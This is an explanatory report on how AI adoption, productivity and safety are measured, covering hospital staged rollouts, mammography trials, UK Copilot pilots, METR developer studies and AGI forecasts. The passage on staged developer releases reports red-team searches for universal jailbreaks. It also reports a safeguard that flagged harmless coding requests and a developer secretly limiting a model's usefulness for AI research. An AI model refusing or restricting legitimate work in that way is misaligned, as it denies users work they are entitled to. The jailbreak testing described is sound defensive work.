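Adoption figures for 2026 vary widely because they count different things. The US Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% did from December 2025 to early May 2026. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* reports that the share was a quarter by December 2026, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

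This survey counts every firm equally, so a clinic whose receptionist drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as the Mayo Clinic. Large employers use AI more, so weighting firms by their number of employees raises the adoption rate. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted this way.

The older figures in the series are not comparable with the newer ones because, until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked a narrower question, covering only AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Joining the two series would make the change in wording look like a jump in adoption. Use was already growing quickly before the change. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

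Surveys of workers produce different estimates. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. This is higher than the share of American firms that use AI at all in the Census survey only because McKinsey surveys a different set of companies, so dividing one figure by the other would be meaningless.

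Developers measure adoption by counting users. OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), and a month later Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land. Many people use both, many of them only outside work.

Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) uses the Federal Reserve's economic model to compare the US economy with one that had no boom in data-centre building. It estimates that the building has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported, and that the accompanying stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. These figures measure the effect of spending, and would be much the same if nobody ever used the finished data centres.

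| What the figure counts | Latest figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US firms using AI in any function (Census) | About 25%, December 2026 | How much each firm uses it |
| US employees using AI daily at work (Gallup) | 16%, third quarter of 2026 | Whether it helps |
| Companies reporting any profit effect (McKinsey) | 37%, August 2026 | The size of the effect |
| People using OpenAI's products weekly | 1.2 billion, September 2026 | Whether the use is for work |
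| People using the Gemini app monthly (Alphabet) | Over 1 billion, October 2026 | Whether the use is for work |
| Rise in US GDP from building data centres (Furman) | 0.3%, or 0.6% with the stock boom | Productivity gains from using AI |

Furman warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses, partly because its estimates come from calm periods. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large" and leaves them out of his calculation. Carollo and colleagues also find small effects and think the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI.

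CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that output per hour of work rose by about 2.5% in the year to early 2026, but total factor productivity rose by only 0.07% after an adjustment for how hard firms were working their existing staff and equipment. Both supporters of the J-curve and people who think AI is of little use would expect weak figures at this stage, so the national data cannot yet show who is right.

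### Radiology since 2016

Radiologists have had longer than most professionals to see how quickly AI capability turns into use. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* quotes the 2016 passage in which Geoffrey Hinton compared them to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and not yet looked down. Hinton advised against training more radiologists because it was "completely obvious" to him that AI would do better than them within five years.

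The number of radiologists at the Mayo Clinic has grown 55% since then, to more than 400, while the department adopted AI. Lohr (2025), in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, found that radiology and cardiology were the heaviest users of the clinic's 250-plus models, and that the radiology department had its own 40-person AI team. One of their tools measures kidney volume, which Theodora Potretzke, a radiologist who helped design it, used to do largely by hand. The tool saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each examination.

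National figures show the same pattern. An essay by Deena Mousa, quoted by Gans, reports that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, and that radiologists' average pay was 48% higher than in 2015.

Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over image-based diagnosis from his advice about training radiologists. The prediction has partly come true. AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, according to Knowable Magazine. But Mousa points out that most radiology models detect a single finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work. American rules also require a new approval when a developer retrains a model, and insurers worry that one faulty model could harm many patients.

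The advice about training fails even if AI reads images perfectly, because diagnosis takes only about a third of radiologists' time. They also supervise scans, teach, and discuss results with other doctors. If h is two thirds and AI does the rest ten times faster, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.4. A hospital would then need fewer radiologists only if its workload grew by less than about 40%.

AI can also create work. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford told Imaging Technology News, in *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because someone has to decide which of the findings are real. If this checking takes a share a of the original working time, the formula becomes

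S = 1 / [h + a + (1 − h)/k]

With the same figures as before, if checking took 10% of the original time, the speed-up would fall to 1.25. At 30% there would be no speed-up, even though the AI read every image ten times faster than a person.

The shortage has moved to taking scans, which AI hardly affects, and reading scans faster does not help when nobody is available to take them. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 radiologic technologists, the staff who position patients and take the images. That is roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have.

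Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly, that he meant only image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. For a hospital, the timing mattered most, because an American who entered medical school in 2016 would be finishing specialist training about now. A country that had followed his advice would be missing those radiologists during a shortage.

Gans goes further and calls radiology a canary in a coal mine. It was the job most obviously at risk, and because it is thriving, he thinks people should be more confident that AI will not displace workers elsewhere. One profession is too little evidence for that conclusion. The number of radiologists might have grown because patients are older and doctors order more scans, with AI making little difference. Radiologists have also worked mostly with task-specific systems. A general-purpose model that could read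 any image, write the report and discuss it with the surgeon would take over much of the other two thirds of radiologists' work. In *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an economist who similarly expects most jobs to be reasonably safe unless AI leaps to something like AGI.

### Whether AI will spread faster than electricity

Sarma and colleagues noted that software spreads over existing networks and that a capable AI might help deploy itself, for example by connecting a model to a records system or writing instructions for staff. Supporters of the path view conclude that the forty years between the first factory motors and the surge of the 1920s are no guide to how fast AI will be adopted. David and Wright would partly agree. They thought it was legitimate to use the dynamo to explain why computers had not yet brought the expected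 gains, but warned against using it to predict the computer's future path.

People gained access to AI much faster than to electric lighting. Two decades after the invention of the light bulb, 3% of American homes had electric lighting. Tech.eu reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its launch.

Use by firms is harder to compare, because the figure for AI is a share of firms and the figure for motors is a share of power. A quarter of American firms used AI four years after ChatGPT appeared, while motors supplied under 5% of factory power some seventeen years after factories first used them. A printing works with one small motor in 1890 would have counted as an adopter under the Census Bureau's question. A fair comparison would use the share of all work that AI does, which none of these surveys measures. Gallup's 16% for daily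 use comes a little closer, and it suggests that AI is still a small part of most people's jobs.

If AI were already speeding up its own adoption, firms would probably find themselves using it sooner than they had planned. TechInformed reports that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expectations with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25%, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Adoption went from falling short of expectations to slightly exceeding them, but this may only mean that firms have become better at predicting it.

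The partial-automation formula also applies to adoption. Suppose a hospital needs 30 months to introduce a system: 18 for software and documentation, and 12 for approvals, negotiations with staff and supervised practice. If AI did the first part ten times faster, the project would take about 14 months. A hospital that saved this much time on every project would change much faster than the factories did. But to finish a project in a few weeks, it would also have to shorten the approvals, negotiations and practice.

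Later adopters of electricity moved faster than the pioneers. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a follower can copy a technology without repeating the mistakes made in developing it. Software is easier to copy than a factory, so once a few hospitals find a good way to organise work around AI, others might follow within a few years.

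Britain copied the equipment but gained less from it. Its manufacturing productivity grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, far below the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to schooling, because American employers could hire many more high school graduates who could readily learn new routines.

The figures on profit and productivity also come from AI that is already out of date. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026 and McKinsey published its survey in August, both before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. The weak results are good evidence that organisations had been slow to benefit from earlier models, but much weaker evidence about models that can finish a day's work unattended, since those leave less of the job for people to reorganise.

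New organisations may show the difference first, because they have no old plant to replace. Here & Now's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes "AI-native" radiology practices, which claim to make radiologists more efficient and in some cases to improve diagnosis. They resemble the single-storey factories that owners designed around unit drive. If the claims are right, these practices should be able to read more scans per radiologist than an ordinary department with the same software, without losing accuracy.

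## How a staged rollout works

A hospital can check such claims by testing a system on its own cases before it reorganises anything. In a *staged rollout*, it introduces the system in steps, each larger than the last, and takes each step only if the previous one met a set standard. The early steps are cheap and put few patients at risk. Managers should write down each standard before the results arrive, because a team that has spent six months on a pilot can usually find a reason to judge it successful.

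The table shows how a staged rollout might work for a hospital that wants a general-purpose model to draft discharge letters. The thresholds are examples, and a hospital would make them stricter where an error could do more harm.

| Step | What the hospital does | Evidence that opens the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the use | Measures how long letters take now and how often they contain serious errors | A baseline, a written definition of "serious error" and a named person in charge |
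| Test on past cases | Runs the model on old records | No serious error in 300 randomly chosen cases |
| Run silently | Has the model draft letters from live records, without showing them to staff | The same standard on live data, including at busy times |
| Pilot with a comparison group | Gives the drafts to some wards, chosen at random | Measured time falls and errors do not rise |
| Widen in stages | Adds a few wards at a time | The results hold in each new group |
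| Monitor | Checks a random sample of letters every month | Errors stay below a preset trigger |
| Keep a way back | Keeps the old procedure usable from the first day of the pilot | Staff have practised returning to it |

Testing an AI system on past cases can provide evidence quickly, but only about some questions. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021) tested an AI system on the earlier mammograms of 429 Swedish women with *interval cancer*, breast cancer that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round. The system scored each woman's risk from 1 to 10, and two radiologists judged whether it had marked the right place. A test like this can show that AI might have caught cancers people missed, but not how many healthy women it would have called back, because every woman in the sample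 had cancer.

A silent run uses new cases as they arrive, so it also exposes practical faults, such as a test result that reaches the record an hour after the model has drafted the letter. A hospital can then give the system a little influence. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an example, the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a preset level, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could add cases to the meeting but not remove them, so its mistakes were more likely to waste time than to cause a cancer to be missed.

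### What 300 clean cases can show

Suppose the model makes a serious error in a share p of letters. If the errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n randomly chosen letters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean test is the one that would produce such a test only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, p is 0.99%, so a hospital that finds no serious error in 300 cases can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of cases is a shortcut that gives approximately the same limit.

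An error rate just under 1% may still be too high, since a hospital that sends 40,000 letters a year could be sending almost 400 with serious errors. Getting the upper limit down to 0.1%, which might be reasonable for wrong doses, would take about 3,000 cases without a serious error. The right threshold also depends on doctors' current error rate. If they make serious errors in 2% of letters, a 1% rate would be an improvement.

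One error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. The hospital could allow for one error by planning a test of about 475 cases, but it has to choose that number at the start. If it keeps adding cases until the result looks good, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The test is also hard to pass. A model with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would complete 300 cases without an error only 22% of the time. Even a model with a rate of 0.1% would fail about one test in four. A failed test is a reason to look at the errors and perhaps run a larger test, but it doesn't prove that the model is worse than the standard.

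All these figures assume that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 80%, a clean test puts the true rate below about 1.25%. Reviewers who read fluent, well-organised letters all afternoon may well miss more, so it is worth planting a few known errors to see how many they find.

### One model, twenty tasks

A task-specific system needs one such test, while a general-purpose model that staff use for 20 different tasks needs 20, or 6,000 cases in total. Each task needs its own test because a model's success at writing discharge letters is only weak evidence that it will assign billing codes correctly.

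Testing only 300 cases in total, 15 from each task, saves work but can miss a high error rate on a single task. Suppose the model makes no serious errors at 19 tasks but gets one in ten wrong when it converts adult doses for children. The pooled error rate is 0.5%, well below the limit, and there is a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) that the sample contains no errors. Fifteen dose conversions without a serious error would only put the error rate for that task below about 18%.

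Even 6,000 cases are too few for 95% confidence about all 20 tasks together. A task with an error rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing its test, so if all 20 tasks had that error rate, there would be a 64% chance of at least one passing. To reach 95% confidence, the hospital would need about 600 error-free cases for each task, or 12,000 in total. Few hospitals can review that many, so most would do better to approve two or three tasks and add others later.

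A task-specific system can therefore be cheaper to approve, even when a general-purpose model is more accurate.

### The Swedish mammography trial

MASAI, a trial in Sweden's public breast screening programme, is the best example of evidence for a task-specific system. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

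The trial included a safety check after the first 80,033 women to make sure that detection had not fallen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.052), but this check was meant to rule out harm. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and radiologists called back 2.2% of women screened with AI and 2.0% of those screened without it.

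*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that a later analysis found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and 44% less reading work for radiologists. Most of the additional cancers were small, invasive tumors that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The type of cancer matters because screening can also do harm by finding growths that would never have made a woman ill.

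Higher detection did not show whether the AI was also missing dangerous cancers, so the main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance that this rate must not be more than 20% higher with AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

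| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening passed because 18% is below the 20% limit. But the interval also includes zero difference, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity improved by a statistically significant amount, but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules.

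The trial had to be large because the outcome is rare. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates work out to only about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Hospitals face the same difficulty with any rare error. A pilot needs about 2,300 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 2%. A test on 300 past cases can rule out a high error rate, but a pilot of that size can't reliably show that the new system is as safe as the old one.

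### Britain's Copilot pilots

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* recommends a staged approach to AI in public services called "Scan > Pilot > Scale". Officials first match AI's capabilities to important public problems. They then start pilots quickly, evaluate them and publish the results. Central funding helps successful pilots spread to other organisations. For example, an NHS fund gave £21 million to twelve imaging networks covering 66 hospital trusts.

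The plan also proposes procurement gates, with light controls on small pilots and heavier ones as spending grows. These protect public money, but a cheap system can still make dangerous errors. The plan does not define what makes a pilot successful. A year later, the UK government promised to scale "proven" tools nationwide, and the choice of tools would depend largely on what it accepted as proof.

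In late 2024, in its largest trial of a general-purpose system, the UK government gave 20,000 officials Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reported that users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. Users estimated these savings themselves, and nobody timed their work. Near the end of the trial, 7,115 users picked a range for their daily saving, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The evaluators averaged the midpoints, counting the top range as 60 minutes.

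The survey is good evidence that many people liked Copilot, since 82% of respondents said they would not want to go back to working without it. But it is weak evidence of how much time Copilot saved, because there was no comparison group and people who find a tool useless may not bother to answer a survey about it. If the roughly 13,000 users who did not answer saved no time, the average saving would have been about nine minutes.

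The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) improved on this by also surveying 2,535 staff without Copilot. After adjusting for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI, the department's economists estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. But licences had gone to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and nobody had measured staff with or without Copilot before the trial. Both groups also estimated their own times, so the comparison could remove only some of the bias.

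The Department for Business and Trade was more sceptical about its own 1,000 Copilot licences. It asked users to keep a diary for a week, then counted time as lost if they threw away Copilot's output or did a task only because they had Copilot. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) shows that this cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours per task to 0.6. Image generation went from a saving of an hour and a half to a loss of half an hour.

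The department also watched a few people do the same tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and an analyst scored the results without knowing who had used it.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising reports | 12 min 37 s | 41 min 34 s | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7 min 30 s | 7 min 43 s | 4.3 | 4 |
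| Making slides | 10 min 47 s | 18 min 30 s | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25 min 1 s | 20 min 33 s | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Together, the four tasks took 37% less time with Copilot, but the results differed by task. Copilot users were slower and less accurate at data analysis, where the diaries had recorded a saving, and they made slides quickly but poorly. A manager who saw only the 37% figure would probably buy Copilot for everyone. Only eleven people took part in these sessions, so the exact numbers mean little, but the department had good reason to look at each task separately.

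The department's evaluation found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement. The department admits that it collected little data on this question. The evaluation therefore gives a finance director little basis for assuming that the time saved will lead to fewer staff or more output, though it doesn't show that Copilot failed.

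Newer government evaluations have used larger samples of real questions. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots of an assistant that answers questions about services such as tax, benefits and visas. More than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions, and the team measured accuracy, safety and users' trust. With that many questions, it is practical to examine each subject separately, but even a 1% error rate would have meant about 260 wrong answers.

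### Developers who felt faster

METR tested whether people can judge how much time AI saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one.

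Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The trial involved few people, early-2025 tools and projects its participants knew unusually well, so the slowdown may not apply to other programmers. For anyone planning a pilot, the slowdown matters less than the fact that experts who had just finished the work still thought AI had saved them time.

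The British government's trial of coding assistants, which began in November 2024, relied on that kind of judgement. The Government Digital Service's *AI coding assistant trial* (2025) covered 2,500 licences, combined surveys with automatic usage data, and reported a saving of 56 minutes a day. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* notes the evaluators' warnings that savings on different tasks might overlap and that optimism might have inflated the answers. The evaluators also said that the trial would not influence procurement, so it did not serve as a gate.

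METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now made the original group 18% faster, with a confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The estimate for the new programmers was 4% faster, and its interval also included no effect.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks AI helped most. Other participants ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any single task had taken.

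People have meanwhile begun to report much larger gains from AI. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, and median estimates of how much it increased the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, possibly because they remembered the first trial. AI had improved a great deal in the year since that trial, so a large speed-up is plausible, but the survey can't establish its size.

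The second experiment shows why a hospital should run the comparison early. Once doctors have used AI to write letters for a year, few will volunteer for the group without it. Assigning whole wards to work with or without AI for a fixed period also prevents staff from saving tedious letters for days when they have AI.

### Staged release by developers

AI developers also stage their releases, mainly to prevent misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to major technology firms, a bank and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic would not offer a model of this class to everyone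 until it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs.

On June 2, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built the safeguards needed for general release. A week later, the company judged its safeguards good enough and launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. It gave only vetted partners access to Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with some safeguards removed.

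The evidence for opening this gate came from attempts to break the safeguards. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, and had found none. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. If successful attacks came at random, finding none in 1,000 hours would suggest a rate of fewer than one per 330 hours of effort. Attackers can easily spend more time than that, and they learn from each other's failures, so the result supports a cautious release more than it supports confidence in the safeguards.

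Anthropic has kept this two-track arrangement. It offers the latest version, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted security teams and life scientists, and releases the same underlying model to the public under the name Fable 5.2, with safeguards that limit it in risky areas.

A hospital can learn little from a general release about whether the model will work there, because Anthropic's gate concerned cyberattacks and weapons rather than tasks such as writing discharge letters. The safeguards can also change which model does the hospital's work. At launch, Fable 5 passed requests on sensitive subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but it affected most requests about biology and chemistry, so Opus 4.8 could have answered most of a hospital laboratory's questions.

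### When the supplier changes the model

Test results apply only to the version tested. If the supplier replaces the model, 300 error-free cases from the old one put no upper limit on the new one's error rate. The new model may well be better on average, but jaggedness means it can still be worse at a particular task.

The Swedish mammography trial used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared it with version 2.1 on the same screening data. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. Under the trial's rules, this would send more cancers to two radiologists instead of one. The share of interval cancers given the highest score was about the same, at 44.5% with the new version and 45.0% with the old. The upgrade looks like an improvement, but nobody has tested it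 against the trial's main outcome.

Good evidence about a product often arrives after the product has changed. The Swedish trial's final results came three years after the last woman entered it. The Department for Business and Trade published *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026) in September 2026, eighteen months after its trial of the AI assistant ended. Sometimes the product changes during the trial. Microsoft updated Copilot so often during the Australian Government's evaluation that agencies used different versions.

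Suppliers can also change a model without telling anyone. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had secretly limited the model's usefulness for AI research and reversed the policy a day after launch when researchers objected. A hospital would have had no reason to notice that limit, but a similar one on medical questions could have invalidated its tests.

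The usual defence is a contract that fixes the version and requires notice of changes. The British action plan, by contrast, recommends clauses that oblige contractors to keep assessing and adopting newer technology. Both aims are reasonable if each new version must pass the earlier gates before it replaces the old one.

Retesting can take less work than the first test. The hospital can run both versions silently on the same new cases and have people review only the cases where the two differ in substance. The new version's error rate cannot exceed the old version's rate plus the share of cases where the two disagree. If the old rate is below 1% and the versions agree on all 300 new cases, the new rate is below about 2%, with at least 90% confidence. That may be enough for routine letters, but doses would need a full retest.

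### Monitoring and a way back

Success in a few wards doesn't guarantee success in the rest, because the first wards tend to have keen staff and tidy records. Researchers have therefore studied mammography AI in routine use, including in Germany (*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). The European panel's position paper cites non-randomised studies in which cancer detection was 17% and 18% higher with AI. Without random assignment, other differences might explain part of those gains, but the results suggest that the benefit is not confined to one carefully run trial.

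Someone has to keep checking the system after each expansion. Suppose a hospital reviews 300 random letters a month and expects serious errors in 1% of them, or about three. If it stopped the system for every serious error, it would stop almost every month. If it instead investigates only when it finds seven or more, it will have a false alarm about once every two and a half years while the error rate stays at 1%. If the true rate rises to 3%, the hospital has about an 80% chance of noticing in the first month. Some harms, such as interval cancers, take longer to appear and need a separate count that may run for years.

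A supplier can also withdraw a model. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic suspended it for every user because the US government had imposed export controls on it. Access returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), with a new safeguard that flagged harmless coding requests more often. A hospital that had built its discharge process around Fable 5 would have spent 19 days needing another way to write letters, and the system would have behaved slightly differently when it returned.

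A second supplier helps only if its model has passed the same tests. The old procedure is a safer fallback if staff can still follow it. One programmer in METR's second experiment said working without AI was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Each ward could write its letters without AI one day a month, which would keep staff in practice and give the hospital fresh figures for comparison.

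## How forecasts of general AI are made and what they say

A hospital can test how well a model writes discharge letters, but it has to rely on forecasters to estimate when a far more capable model will arrive. Some forecasters survey AI researchers or question the same panel repeatedly. Others collect estimates from anyone willing to give one, or extend a measured trend until it reaches a threshold. The dates they predict range from 2028 to the next century, partly because they are forecasting different events.

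### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), Grace's team invited about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team tried to avoid a lopsided sample by paying respondents and by mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in the invitation, so that it would not mainly attract people worried about AI. The 15% response rate is ordinary for a mailing of this size. Researchers with a first degree from Asia replied less often than others and expected human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample might have given slightly earlier dates.

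The main question was about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts randomly assigned each person one of two versions of the question. Some people estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach a given level, such as 50%, while others estimated the chance of HLMI within a given number of years. Either way, each person supplied three points, for example a 10% chance within ten years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60.

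AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve through each respondent's points, then averaged all 1,714 curves. The average curve reached a 10% chance in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In a smaller survey a year earlier, it reached 50% in 2060.

This doesn't mean that half the researchers expected HLMI by 2047. Suppose five researchers put the chance of HLMI by that year at 90% and five put it at 10%. Their average is 50%, although none of them gave that estimate. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question about the same event can move the middle date by 10 to 15 years.

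AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the next survey, from 2024. Its full title describes advanced AI as "sooner than we thought", so expectations had evidently moved earlier again. But even these respondents had not yet used o3, let alone an agent that could finish a day's work unattended.

### Every task or every job

In 2023 AI Impacts asked a different group of respondents about the *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. On average, they gave it a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the 50% date for HLMI. In the 2022 survey, the 50% date for full automation was 2164.

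Taken literally, the two answers conflict. Jobs are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation is forecast for later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. But AI Impacts asked when all occupations would become *automatable*, not when employers would automate them, so slow adoption should not have affected the answers.

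A more likely explanation is that people picture different things when they read the two words. "Task" brings to mind something short and well defined, such as reading a scan, while "occupation" brings to mind a whole job, such as a ward sister's, which involves persuading, noticing and improvising. If so, the people who answered about occupations may have been thinking harder about what machines would have to do, but they may also have been considering factors that have little to do with ability, such as patients' preference for a human nurse.

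*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) treats the two questions as attempts to measure the same thing and pools the answers. The combined curve reaches a 20% probability in 2048 and 80% in 2103. It summarizes what researchers thought in 2023 better than the much-quoted 2047 does, because it includes the people who were asked the other question. But it is much less useful to a planner, since even the middle 60% of the probability covers 55 years.

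### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys many of the same people, so changes in the results are less likely to reflect a change in who replied. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The organisers put the same questions to members of the public and to *superforecasters*, people with a strong measured record of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth survey wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

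LEAP's definition of AGI is unusually exact. The system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional, as measured in 2025, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost at most five times as much as the human labour it replaces. If a doctor's work on a set of referrals costs $100, the system would have to do the same work for $500 or less.

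This standard roughly matches the expert level for general AI on the "Levels of AGI" grid. GPT-6 Astra could outperform 90% of accountants and still fall short of it if it were only average at architecture.

The organisers asked for two numbers: the chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, supposing it did, the year. The median expert put the chance at 80%. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All three dates assume that AGI does arrive this century, so to get the overall odds a reader has to multiply:

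P(AGI by a given year) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by that year, if before 2100)

| Year | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the experts think it somewhat more likely than not that there will be no AGI by 2050, so it would be wrong to report that "experts expect AGI by 2050". Linear interpolation between the rows for 2050 and 2065 puts the chance at 50% in about 2057. The overall figures are approximate because they multiply the medians of two separate questions, and the median expert on one may not be the median expert on the other. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

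The question also counts AGI as having arrived when more than half of LEAP's panellists agree that it exists, so the experts were predicting their colleagues' opinions. This is easy to miss, as an earlier LEAP result shows. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the institute first presented the result as a plain probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, then corrected the wording after criticism. The 23% figure was the share of panellists who the average expert thought would say that the rapid scenario best matched events, not the probability of that scenario.

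This probably makes the forecast dates for AGI later, because a panel could argue for years about a system that already met the definition.

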